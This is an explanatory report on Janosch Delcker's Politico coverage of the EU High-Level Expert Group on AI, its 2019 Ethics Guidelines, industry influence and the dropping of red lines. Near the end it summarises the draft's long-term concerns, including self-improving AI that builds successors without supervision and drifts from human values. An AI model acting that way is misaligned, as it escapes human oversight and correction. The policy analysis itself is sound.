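# Janosch Delcker's reporting on the EU expert group on AI and its ethics guidelines

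## Who is Janosch Delcker, and what was the expert group he covered?

Janosch Delcker is a Berlin-based journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe for the political news outlet Politico from January 2018 to November 2020. During that time, the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them to write ethical guidance for the technology. The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines were voluntary for companies and public bodies. Critics, including some of the group's own members, objected to how many seats industry held and to the removal of "red lines", uses of AI that the group would have ruled out altogether. They also suspected that voluntary guidelines would be used to delay legislation.

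### Delcker's career

Delcker came to AI from political reporting. He had worked for Spiegel Online and held a journalism fellowship at Deutsche Welle, Germany's international public broadcaster, before he joined Politico in 2015. There he covered German national politics, the German parliament and security policy, according to *Delcker to exit Politico* (Thompson, 2020), a short notice on a site that tracks media job moves. Politico made him its full-time AI correspondent in January 2018. Delcker describes Politico on his own website as the first major publication in the world to create such a post. The Berlin conference re:publica calls him the world's first AI correspondent on its speaker page, *Janosch Delcker*, but this is weak confirmation because speakers often supply such texts themselves.

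Delcker took up the post two months before the Commission invited applications to the expert group and left four months after the group's mandate ended, so he was on the beat for the group's entire existence. His role in AI: Decoded, Politico's AI newsletter, is harder to establish because neither his biography nor Thompson's notice mentions it.

From February 2021 until 2025, he was chief technology correspondent at Deutsche Welle. The German publisher C.H. Beck released his first book, *Der Gedanken-Code* ("The Mind Code"), in September 2024. It is about what he calls mind-reading AI, systems on the border between AI and neurotechnology (devices that measure or influence the nervous system) that are getting better at analysing what people think and feel. He argues that these systems could do societies a great deal of good but that people could also use them in abhorrent ways, and that they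 will soon reach large parts of daily life while the companies behind them keep quiet. In his re:publica talk *Mind-reading AI*, Delcker (2025) set out to explain what governments must do to protect people's thoughts.

### Why the Commission wanted an expert group

The group grew out of the AI strategy that the Commission presented in April 2018. The strategy aimed to raise investment in AI, prepare for the social and economic changes it would bring, and put a suitable ethical and legal framework in place. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by Nathalie Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the most detailed inside account of what followed. Denmark, Finland, Britain and Germany had begun their own work on AI ethics, as had governments and organisations outside the EU, and a company selling across the single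 European market could not easily tell which principles to respect. The Commission wanted one European framework that was more practical than another list of values.

The other motive was competition, which officials openly acknowledged. At the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, Khalil Rouhana, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, told the members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in AI investment and had to catch up. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record his target of €20 billion a year after 2020. He also asked the members to protect fundamental rights and European values in everything they delivered. A colleague from the office of Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for digital affairs, added that there was "no time to lose". Ethics was therefore part of an industrial strategy from the first day, which helps explain why the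 group had to work so quickly, though it does not discredit the work.

The Commission chose the 52 members from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The members worked in universities, business and civil society, came from 28 countries, and 44 per cent of them were women. The division of seats between industry and everyone else soon became a separate dispute. Rouhana announced at the first meeting that one of the members, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, would chair the group; the minutes record no vote. Ala-Pietilä was a businessman who chaired the boards of companies including the packaging company Huhtamaki and the media company Sanoma, according to *Europe steps up focus on regulating AI*, a report on the trade site Telecoms.com.

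Officials divided the members into two working groups, each with its own chair and rapporteur. One worked on the Guidelines, which are for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and the other on the Policy and Investment Recommendations, which appeared in June 2019 and are for governments and the EU institutions. The experts also steered the European AI Alliance, an online forum where anyone could comment.

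This arrangement put ethical guidance ahead of advice on legislation. During questions at the first meeting, someone argued that consumers needed a legal framework developed in parallel with the ethical one, and that the group's mandate should reflect this. The Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections, but the order of the two tasks did not change.

### From draft to publication

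The group had six months to produce a first draft and three more to revise it. That was little time for 52 people who also had a second report to write, and Smuha reports heavy criticism of the timetable, notably from the members. They met in person nine times before adopting the text in March 2019.

Under the rules of procedure, members had to seek consensus and could vote only if they failed to reach it. A member who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Smuha takes this to mean that no camp could impose its views on the others. That is a reasonable reading, but her role makes her an interested witness, and a consensus rule also gives leverage to whoever is willing to hold out longest. Signing also didn't prove agreement on every point, as the group noted on the first page of the Guidelines that members did not necessarily agree with every statement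 in them.

The draft came out on 18 December 2018. The consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew more than 500 comments, many of which contradicted one another. Some readers found the tone too gloomy about AI and others too cheerful. The experts were just as divided, and argued until the last hour of their last meeting about whether to list artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, among the ethical risks.

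Other comments agreed with one another and led to changes. Several readers asked what to do when principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Many complained that the draft confused ethics with law, and some saw this as a hint of "ethics-washing", the use of ethical talk to fend off binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text. Its main change was to separate "lawful" from "ethical" in the definition of trustworthy AI. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published by the AI HLEG (the group's official abbreviation), had combined the two under "ethical purpose".

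| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components of trustworthy AI | Ethical purpose (including respect for rights and the law); technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
| Ethical principles | Beneficence; non-maleficence; autonomy of humans; justice; explicability | Respect for human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability |
| Requirements | Accountability; data governance; design for all; human oversight; non-discrimination; respect for human autonomy; respect for privacy; robustness; safety; transparency | Accountability; diversity, fairness and non-discrimination; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being; technical robustness and safety; transparency |

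Much of the difference between the two lists of requirements comes from regrouping. Societal and environmental well-being is a new heading, and beneficence, the duty to do good, is no longer among the principles. Smuha counts beneficence among the most disputed points in the process and adds that the disagreement over it was often not between industry and everyone else.

The group had planned to test the document's checklist for developers on a few real cases before releasing it, but ran out of time. It proposed a pilot phase instead, and the Commission agreed. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations tested the checklist and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and the AI Alliance forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Commission had meanwhile extended the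 group's mandate by a year. The group presented the revised checklist in July 2020, the month its mandate ended.

### What the Guidelines contain

The Guidelines have three chapters, which move from the abstract to the concrete. They start from the idea of trustworthy AI, which must be lawful (it complies with the rules that already apply), ethical (it respects principles and values even where no rule applies) and robust (it works reliably, because a well-meant system can still do damage). The first chapter derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights, mainly those in the EU Charter. The least familiar principle is explicability, which in the draft meant that people should be able to understand and audit a system and know its makers' intentions. The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements, and the third breaks the requirements down into questions a developer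 can ask about a particular product.

The requirement of human agency and oversight shows how the steps connect. It is based on the principle of respect for human autonomy, which holds that people who deal with an AI system should stay able to make their own decisions. Its three parts are fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. For oversight, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list three possible arrangements. A human "in the loop" can intervene in each decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" monitors the system while it runs and intervenes when something goes wrong. A human "in command" looks at the system's overall effects and decides whether and when to use it.

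Suppose a company builds software to rank job applicants and works through the pilot version of the checklist. Its staff would answer whether they had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment, since a bad ranking could harm those rights. They would consider whether the software might unintentionally interfere with a recruiter's own judgement, and whether to tell users that an algorithm had produced the result. Because the software enters a work process, they would also explain how they had divided the tasks between it and the people using it, so that human control was meaningful in practice.

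These questions are much more concrete than "respect human autonomy", and a conscientious team could learn something from them. But several are about whether the company has thought about a problem, and there is no pass mark. A firm could truthfully report that it had considered everything on the list and still sell software that rejects good candidates for bad reasons. The group warned in the draft that trustworthy AI was not a matter of ticking boxes.

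In the stricter section on trade-offs, the group held that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other goods. Where a developer can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is firm language for a voluntary document, though in practice it leaves the developer to judge what is acceptable. The Guidelines close with examples of beneficial uses of AI and of uses that cause "critical concerns", including the tracking of individuals, AI systems that pass for human, and lethal autonomous weapons.

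The Guidelines are not binding, because a Commission expert group cannot make law and this one had instructions to write non-binding guidance. The European Commission said on its page about the pilot that neither the Guidelines nor the checklist creates legal rights or obligations. It also noted that the Guidelines give no advice on the "lawful" component of trustworthy AI, on the assumption that people will obey existing laws, so the group worked out only two of the three components. In the draft, the experts had promised a way for organisations to sign up formally. When the revised checklist appeared in July 2020, companies still had no self-certification scheme or other formal way to show that they followed it, according to *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

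The Guidelines had political backing. Smuha notes that the Commission runs around 700 expert groups and rarely devotes a Communication, a formal policy statement that all the commissioners have to agree on, to a report by one of them. It issued one for the Guidelines on the day they were published. The Communication supported the seven requirements and encouraged everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI to apply them, though companies faced no penalty if they declined.

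## What did Politico report about Europe's bet on ethical AI, and was the bet sound?

Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the Guidelines, so they needed another reason to follow them. The Commission hoped that ethics would be profitable because people would trust European AI and choose it over American or Chinese products. Delcker wrote about this hope in March 2019, three weeks before the Guidelines came out, under the headline "Europe's silver bullet in global AI battle: Ethics". His articles were not available, so this account rests on sources that cite or describe them.

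### Which articles are Delcker's

The philosopher Luciano Floridi lists the March article under Delcker's name in his May 2019 commentary, *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. Two other sources confirm that the article exists, but not who wrote it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, dates it to 17 March in *Europe's Silver Bullet in Global AI battle* (2019), and Axios lists the headline as further reading in *An international push for AI ethics* (2019). Erik Brattberg, Raluca Csernatoni and Venesa Rugova cite three more pieces by Delcker in a 2020 paper on European AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington.

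| Date | Article | Cited by | Cited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2019 | *Finland's Grand AI Experiment* | Carnegie Endowment | Finland's AI courses |
| 17 March 2019 | *Europe's silver bullet in global AI battle: Ethics* | Floridi | The objection that Europe must lead in AI before it can lead in ethical AI |
| 23 May 2019 | *US to Endorse New OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* | Carnegie Endowment | American support for the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries |
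| 18 December 2019 | An edition of the newsletter *AI: Decoded* | Carnegie Endowment | AI in France |

The December byline shows that Delcker wrote at least one edition of AI: Decoded. Floridi cites Delcker's March article for the objection, but Delcker was probably reporting it rather than giving his own opinion, since in ITIF's short excerpt one of ITIF's own experts tells Politico something very similar.

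Delcker may have written other Politico pieces on the subject, but the sources that describe them give no byline. One appeared on 25 April 2018, the day the Commission presented its AI strategy. It opened by calling ethics Europe's "secret weapon" in the race with the United States and China, according to Delft Design for Values' *In Global AI Race, Europe Pins Hopes on Ethics* (2018). The idea was therefore circulating before the expert group existed.

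Later in 2018 Politico reported that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair, had advised Europeans not to overregulate AI if they wanted to stay competitive. He also thought Europe's economic success would depend on rules that foster innovation, according to *EU ethics chair warns against premature regulation of AI*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June 2019 Politico obtained the final draft of the group's Recommendations, EM360Tech reported.

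### How ethics could pay

On the day the Guidelines came out, Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for digital matters, called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe". Meyer (2019), in *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race*, reports that he also said ethics would help people trust the technology and so benefit from it more fully. Csernatoni (2019), in the policy brief *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?*, explains the reasoning behind such statements, which is that consumers will eventually favour European developers' products over others if those developers meet high ethical and human rights standards.

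The bet only works if buyers care enough about ethics to choose a product for it, and can tell which products deserve their trust. European companies must also be better at making such products than their rivals, who could otherwise copy the selling point. And the products have to be good enough in other respects that buyers aren't giving up much.

Chris Padilla, who ran government affairs at IBM, told Axios that the EU had gained a first-mover advantage with the Guidelines, as it had with its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies that want to sell in the EU have to follow its rules, and many then apply those rules elsewhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. It depends on the size of the European market, not on what shoppers think about ethics.

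*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) cites European emission standards and product certification as reasons the EU could lead in setting standards for AI. It also lists reduced competitiveness as one possible result of not coordinating AI rules across the EU. But the Guidelines, unlike the GDPR, were voluntary. Binding rules would have given the EU influence over how companies build AI, but they would not necessarily have increased European companies' sales, because American companies could comply too.

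Floridi's defence of the Guidelines is more cautious. He acknowledges that critics see a problem in trying to lead in ethical AI without leading in AI, but replies that "innovate first, fix later" could be a serious mistake, because a scandal might turn the public against AI as it had turned against genetically modified crops. This is a good reason to be careful even if no customer pays extra for ethics, but a weaker reason to expect Europe to overtake anyone, since avoiding a backlash benefits every company that sells in Europe, including foreign ones. Floridi was a member of the expert group and disclosed that Google and the EU, among others, had funded some of his research.

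### Castro's racing driver and the three fallacies

The expert in ITIF's excerpt is Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate. He told Politico that the EU's "softball" approach was "naive" and that Europe would lose out to the United States and China. He compared Europe to a racing driver who is more ethical than the others but loses because his car is no faster.

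The comparison fits a market where buyers care only about performance. It fits a regulated market less well, because a product that fails inspection can't be sold there, even if it performs well. In 2019, however, the EU had no such inspection for AI in general.

Castro was right that Europe was behind in AI, though not on every measure. According to an opinion article published by Euronews (2019), Europe had 769 AI start-ups and China had 383. The article also reported that Europe produced 17,000 AI research papers in 2017 and China 15,000, but that China's annual output had grown by 150 per cent in ten years and Europe's by 70 per cent. The European start-up count is probably too high, since Csernatoni cites a survey in which 40 per cent of European "AI start-ups" did not use AI in their products. Investment is a better measure, and Europe was far behind on it. Csernatoni reports that AI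 start-ups in the United States and those in China each raised more in 2017 alone than EU start-ups did from 2016 to 2018.

In August 2019, Castro expanded his criticism into an opinion article, *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics*, arguing that the European plan rested on three fallacies.

The bet assumed that there is a market for ethical AI. Castro cited a survey by his own centre in which only 19 per cent of Americans said they would pay more for a smart toaster certified as "ethical by design". In a worldwide Ipsos survey, only 12 per cent of people who distrusted the internet said they protected their data with tools such as virtual private networks. The second figure is stronger evidence because it is about what people do. A toaster is a poor test because few people expect one to harm them, whereas a hospital or an employer choosing an AI system has a lot to lose from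 a bad one. If the 19 per cent meant what they said, they would also be a respectable market for many products.

Surveys of Europeans are also weak evidence for the Commission's case. *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* (Ulnicane, 2022) cites a Eurobarometer poll in which 80 per cent of respondents wanted to know when a digital service or app used AI, and 51 per cent thought that ethical AI would require public intervention. These answers are better evidence of support for legislation than of demand for ethical products, because people can want all companies to behave well and still buy the cheapest product.

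Without a label, nobody could properly test whether trust would win customers, because they couldn't compare sales of certified and uncertified products. The Guidelines came without a certificate, so buyers had no easy way to recognise a product that met them. The Commission proposed a voluntary label for low-risk AI in February 2020, as the Carnegie Endowment paper describes.

Castro has stronger evidence against the idea that other countries do not care about AI ethics. President Trump had signed an executive order supporting "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published its own principles, and the United States had joined the OECD's principles, which Delcker wrote about in May. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) compared four large jurisdictions and found that only India had not yet developed ethics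 guidelines. By then dozens of such documents existed around the world, so another set could hardly distinguish European products. None of these documents, including the EU's Guidelines, proves that American, Chinese or European companies behaved ethically.

**The Commission claimed that Europeans are better at making ethical AI.** Castro checked who wrote the papers accepted in 2018 at a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Only 5 per cent of the authors were European and 85 per cent were American, even though the conference took place in Stockholm. This is one specialist event in one year, and research papers are not products. A comparison of how European and American systems treat the people they affect would be more relevant, but neither Castro nor Ansip offered one. The burden of proof was on the Commission, since it claimed the advantage.

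Castro concluded that accuracy, safety and reliability would decide who won. But one of the Guidelines' seven requirements is technical robustness and safety, and a company could improve its product by working on that requirement whether or not its customers cared about ethics. His objection is more convincing for requirements that may reduce performance, such as explaining a system's decisions. Amy Webb, a professor at New York University who did not oppose regulation, similarly told Axios that building in ethics would slow companies down and perhaps make their systems less capable, so developers had no incentive to follow the Guidelines.

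Castro's colleague Eline Chivot was less dismissive of the Guidelines. She told Meyer that the pilot phase was a welcome change from the EU's habit of regulating first and asking questions later. But she thought that trying to beat competitors on ethics instead of value and accuracy was "a losing strategy", and she saw no evidence that the public would only trust AI that could be explained. Chivot (2019) responded to the June Recommendations in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*. She praised practical proposals such as keeping talented researchers in Europe and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, but complained that the group had missed an opportunity to call for reform of the GDPR.

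Both critics worked close to the technology industry. Meyer describes ITIF as a prominent lobbying group for the American tech industry. The Center for Data Innovation calls itself a nonprofit research institute in its comments on the draft Guidelines, *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). American technology companies stood to gain from lighter European rules, and Castro openly worried that the talk of ethics would become a "smoke screen" for more regulation or for import barriers. These ties are a reason to check his figures, especially those from his own centre's survey, but they do not answer his argument. Ansip was not neutral either, since he was defending his own policy.

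### Europe's position in 2025 and 2026

Europe did not become the leader in AI. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) draws on a 2024 report on the EU economy by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Since 2017, 73 per cent of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products run on, had come from the United States and 15 per cent from China. EU companies attracted $8 billion in AI venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion for American companies. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) notes that the most important AI companies, even within the EU, are still American.

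Castro's forecast was therefore right, but that does not show his explanation was. The investment gap already existed in 2016, when companies in North America attracted $15 billion to $23 billion in external AI investment and those in Europe $3 billion to $4 billion, according to McKinsey figures that Ulnicane cites. The voluntary guidelines were published three years later, so they cannot have caused the gap, and there is no sign that they helped to close it.

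Ansip's hope that trust would lead people to use AI more has not fared well either. Draghi found that only 11 per cent of EU firms used AI, against an EU target of 75 per cent by 2030. Several years of promoting trustworthy AI had not been enough to make its use widespread. This does not show that trust is useless, because low use could have many causes, including cost and a shortage of skilled staff.

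The causes matter because EU policy has since turned towards competitiveness. Draghi blamed much of Europe's weak position on inconsistent and restrictive regulation. Csernatoni writes that by May 2025 the Commission had shelved a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and that its new codes of practice were more about helping companies than restraining them. Oleart and Flores Moleón point out that the Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan refers explicitly to an "AI race" in which the EU risks falling behind. Officials had already told the expert group at its first meeting that Europe had to catch up. Ansip had presented ethics as the way to do that, but officials now treated some of the rules as an obstacle.

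Csernatoni thinks this is largely a misdiagnosis. In her view, the main obstacles are a shortage of risk capital, a market still divided along national lines, and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider holds 2 per cent. She accepts that a reputation for strict rules can put off founders and investors, whether or not Europe deserves it. She and Draghi differ partly in emphasis, because rules that vary from country to country also divide the market. But if she is right about capital and infrastructure, weakening safeguards will not speed up European AI development much.

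## Did industry dominate the group, and how did the red lines disappear?

Members of the expert group, where companies and their associations held about half the seats, also argued over whether safeguards would lose Europe business. They disagreed most sharply over a list, drawn up by two members, of AI uses that Europe should rule out altogether. The list was dropped, and one of the two, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, publicly blamed industry. Most of the members' accounts of the dispute come from reporting by netzpolitik.org (a German news site on digital rights), WIRED and EUobserver.

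### Who held the seats

Industry's share of the group depends on whether it includes lobby associations. Metzinger counted 23 members from companies in his slides of 19 March 2019, which the European Parliament has published. *No red lines*, a netzpolitik.org report by Klöver and Fanta that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, also gives 23, or 26 with lobby associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26, but out of a larger total.

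| Count by | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public agencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | 23 | 19 | 10 | no such category | 52 |
| Klöver and Fanta | 26, including 3 from lobby associations | not given | 10 | not given | 52 |
| EUobserver | 26 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 56 |

Metzinger's categories add up to 52, so he must have put the three lobbyists under academia or, more likely, civil society. Without them, civil society would have seven seats, close to EUobserver's six. Klöver and Fanta moved the three to industry but still gave civil society ten seats, so they may have counted them twice. EUobserver does not explain its total of 56, which may include people who replaced departing members.

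Of the group's 52 members, 23 worked for a company and 26 were there to speak for business. The second figure is the better measure of industry's weight because it includes lobbyists, whose job is to represent companies. Neither figure is a majority. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* that the Commission had appointed "a majority of business representatives" compared with a handful from civil society. That is true only if business is compared with civil society alone, in which case business had more than twice as many seats on every count. There were even fewer ethicists, with Metzinger counting four philosophers among the 52.

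The Commission had reason to invite companies, which, as Smuha explains, knew how AI worked in practice and would have to apply the voluntary Guidelines. This justifies giving industry seats, but not half of them. EUobserver reports that, according to internal documents, the EU had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. A Commission spokesperson defended the final selection by citing the members' range of expertise and the balance of gender and geography, and said the group's work "didn't only focus on ethics".

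Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, was unconvinced. His organisation joined the group only because one of its member unions gave up a seat. He told EUobserver that nobody knew the selection criteria. The Commission had published criteria in its call for experts, but these do not explain why one applicant got a seat and another did not.

Ursula Pachl, the member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought industry had more influence than a head count showed. She told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times. Its AI expert Markus Noga was a member, the lobby association DIGITALEUROPE had a seat, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the group's chair, sat on SAP's supervisory board. By the same reasoning, Google was represented twice, since it had its own seat and belonged to DIGITALEUROPE. SAP did not have three votes,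 because DIGITALEUROPE answered to some 65 large companies and Ala-Pietilä had other business interests. But Pachl was right that a chair has more influence than an ordinary member of a group of 52. She also found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

### Academics with industry funding

Three years after the Guidelines came out, EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions that had funding ties, often worth millions of euros, to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Luciano Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford. Floridi also joined a Google advisory council on AI while he was on the expert group. A public outcry led Google to cancel the council a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe throughout his time in the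 group.

Both men denied a conflict of interest. Floridi said he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom, and Renda said Google had no part in choosing him for the chair and had never interfered in his work. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone declared a conflict.

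Such an affiliation is weak evidence of how someone behaved in the group. The Technical University of Vienna is on EUobserver's list, but its professor Sabine Köszegi was among those who objected when Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text. The group rejected the proposal. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, but it campaigned for red lines.

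Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto argues that industry funding can skew expert advice even if it changes nobody's mind. Academics who are critical of the industry are less likely to apply for posts that it funds, so friendlier views become overrepresented among the experts whom governments consult. This could have tilted the group even if no member was improperly influenced. But EUobserver did not compare the members' funding with the positions they took, so whether this happened is an open question.

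### From red lines to critical concerns

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define what nobody should do with AI in Europe. They ran several workshops and, according to Klöver and Fanta, proposed red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, Chinese-style citizen scoring, automated identification of people through facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Bergmann's role shows that industry was not entirely united.

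The best evidence for when the wording changed comes from the law firm Freshfields, which took part in workshops that the group held, and does not depend on Metzinger. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* compares a leaked early draft with the official draft of 18 December 2018. The leaked draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the official draft, the AI HLEG instead listed "critical concerns raised by AI" and admitted that its members did not agree on how far the listed uses raised concerns.

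The main retreat from the red lines came before the public consultation began. Klöver and Fanta point out that the words are missing from the final version, which could suggest that they were removed in the last weeks.

| Proposed red line | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Raises "fundamental ethical concerns"; humans must remain responsible for all casualties; such weapons can also reduce collateral damage | Remains a critical concern, partly in the same words |
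| Citizen scoring | Endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when disproportionate; limited scoring needs a transparent procedure and ideally an opt-out | A concern where it violates fundamental rights; must be transparent and fair, with ways to challenge and correct discriminatory scores |
| Automated identification | Raises "strong concerns" where law or core values do not clearly warrant it; sometimes desirable, for example to detect fraud | The tracking of individuals remains a concern |
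| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine | Remains a concern |

The table draws on Smuha's summary of the final text and on a report by Legal Futures, a British news site for lawyers. Replacing red lines with concerns changed the substance of the guidelines. A red line on facial identification would have meant that a company should not build the product. Under the December wording, the company could build it if the law clearly allowed it or if people consented, and the group asked for new ways to get consent that people actually think about. The passage on covert AI lost much less force, because a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is close to a ban on deceiving them.

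The December draft still contained one flat prohibition, outside the section on concerns. In a passage on citizens' rights, the group wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". A few pages later, it treated large-scale scoring by public authorities as dangerous "especially" when it was disproportionate or broke fundamental rights. The two passages are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the group had softened the list without fully revising the rest of the draft.

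After December, the text became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The concerns had been in the first chapter, right after the ethical principles. In the final version they came at the end, next to examples of AI's opportunities, as Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes. But people gained a way to challenge a discriminatory score, and the group became firmer about conflicts between principles. In December it had written that there was "no set way" to deal with them, whereas in April it declared some rights absolute.

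Metzinger acknowledged this last change in his March slides. He wrote that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines and, directly below that, that there could be situations without any ethically acceptable trade-off. But even if the right to dignity is absolute, someone still has to decide which products violate it. The red lines would have settled that in advance for at least four kinds of AI.

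### Who wanted the words gone

The drafts do not show who asked for the change, so the evidence is testimony from members, mostly from the side that lost. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the many industry representatives had pushed to erase the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had played down the risks of AI and made sure that the term was removed.

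Metzinger went further in a 2022 EUobserver article. He said that after several meetings Ala-Pietilä had told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Both claims rest on Metzinger's word, and EUobserver prints no reply from Ala-Pietilä. The ultimatum is plausible, because the group worked by consensus, and even in a vote the 26 industry members could have denied the other side a majority. A walkout by even some of them would have embarrassed the Commission, which wanted companies to adopt the guidelines.

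Pachl's account supports his on the main point, since she was in the group and named the same camp. She was not neutral either. She and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the group's proposals on regulation, and they disagreed about whether Europe needed stricter laws. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines in time. They thought the pause suited DIGITALEUROPE because it gave its members more time before any binding rules. The Commission's timetable explains the pause at least as well.

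At least one large company, Microsoft, welcomed the new wording. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a repost of a May 2019 WIRED article, quotes a public comment on the December draft by Cornelia Kutterer, who handled EU affairs for Microsoft. She approved of the group's decision to speak of "concerns" rather than "red lines". Microsoft had no seat of its own but belonged to DIGITALEUROPE. Her comment shows that the company saw the wording as a real choice and preferred the weaker version, but it does not show that Microsoft caused the change.

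The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler soon cited Metzinger's story in the journal *Nature* and called on governments to act as a "counterweight to industry power", a remark that also appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* (2019). Benkler was not a member of the group, so his support strengthens the general worry about industry but adds no new evidence about the deletion of the red lines.

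Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment when Klöver and Fanta asked her about it, and she did not respond to EUobserver three years later. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the guidelines were published, she called the result a breakthrough because it came from "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group" and said that the members had worked hard to find consensus. She told WIRED that the work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry. In both cases she defended the group's make-up and the outcome but did not answer Pachl's accusation.

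One can argue against the red lines without appealing to commercial interest, and the December draft contains part of that argument. The group observed that automatic identification can be desirable, for instance to catch money launderers, and that our understanding of rules and principles changes over time. A simple ban would have been broad enough to cover some useful systems. But Metzinger and Bergmann could have met this objection with exceptions, as legislators do, and it is much weaker against a ban on government scoring. If Metzinger remembers the ultimatum correctly, the industry members were in any case objecting to a word. They may have feared that a list of forbidden uses, even in a voluntary document, would become the first draft of a law.

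Industry did not win every argument. Besides rejecting Google's text, the group refused to write its own on Google Docs, after what EUobserver describes as a heated discussion. The academics disagreed about how good the result was. Metzinger began his April 2019 newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, by welcoming Europe's lead in the debate. In an extract that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, yet the best text on the subject in the world. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidelines* (2019) that he was proud to have contributed. He had grown more critical by the time the Commission published its white paper on AI, which he and Metzinger attacked in a newspaper article, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* Its standfirst includes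 the question of whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

### How the long-term risks became a footnote

Metzinger lost a second argument, and here the opponents whom Klöver and Fanta name were academics. The December draft had a sub-section on "potential longer-term concerns", which the group itself described as highly controversial. It gave three examples:

- **Artificial consciousness** means AI systems that have subjective experiences. The group warned that such systems might suffer in large numbers and might need rights of their own.
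- **Artificial moral agents** would reach their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it harder to hold humans responsible.
- **Self-improving artificial general intelligence** would build ever more powerful successors without supervision. It might drift away from human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

The group conceded that these scenarios might be very unlikely. The argument for including them was that the harm could be very high, so it made sense to devote some resources to reducing the uncertainty. Opponents thought the scenarios were unrealistic and did not belong in guidance for companies building AI in 2019.

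Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in. They write that the section then disappeared except for a footnote, according to which some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as examples of "such long-term risks" while many others thought this unrealistic. The word "such" implies that the main text still mentioned long-term risks. The group removed the examples from it, which had given most of the reason to worry. This fits Smuha's account that members widely accepted the need to assess long-term risks but could not agree on whether these included general intelligence and moral agents.

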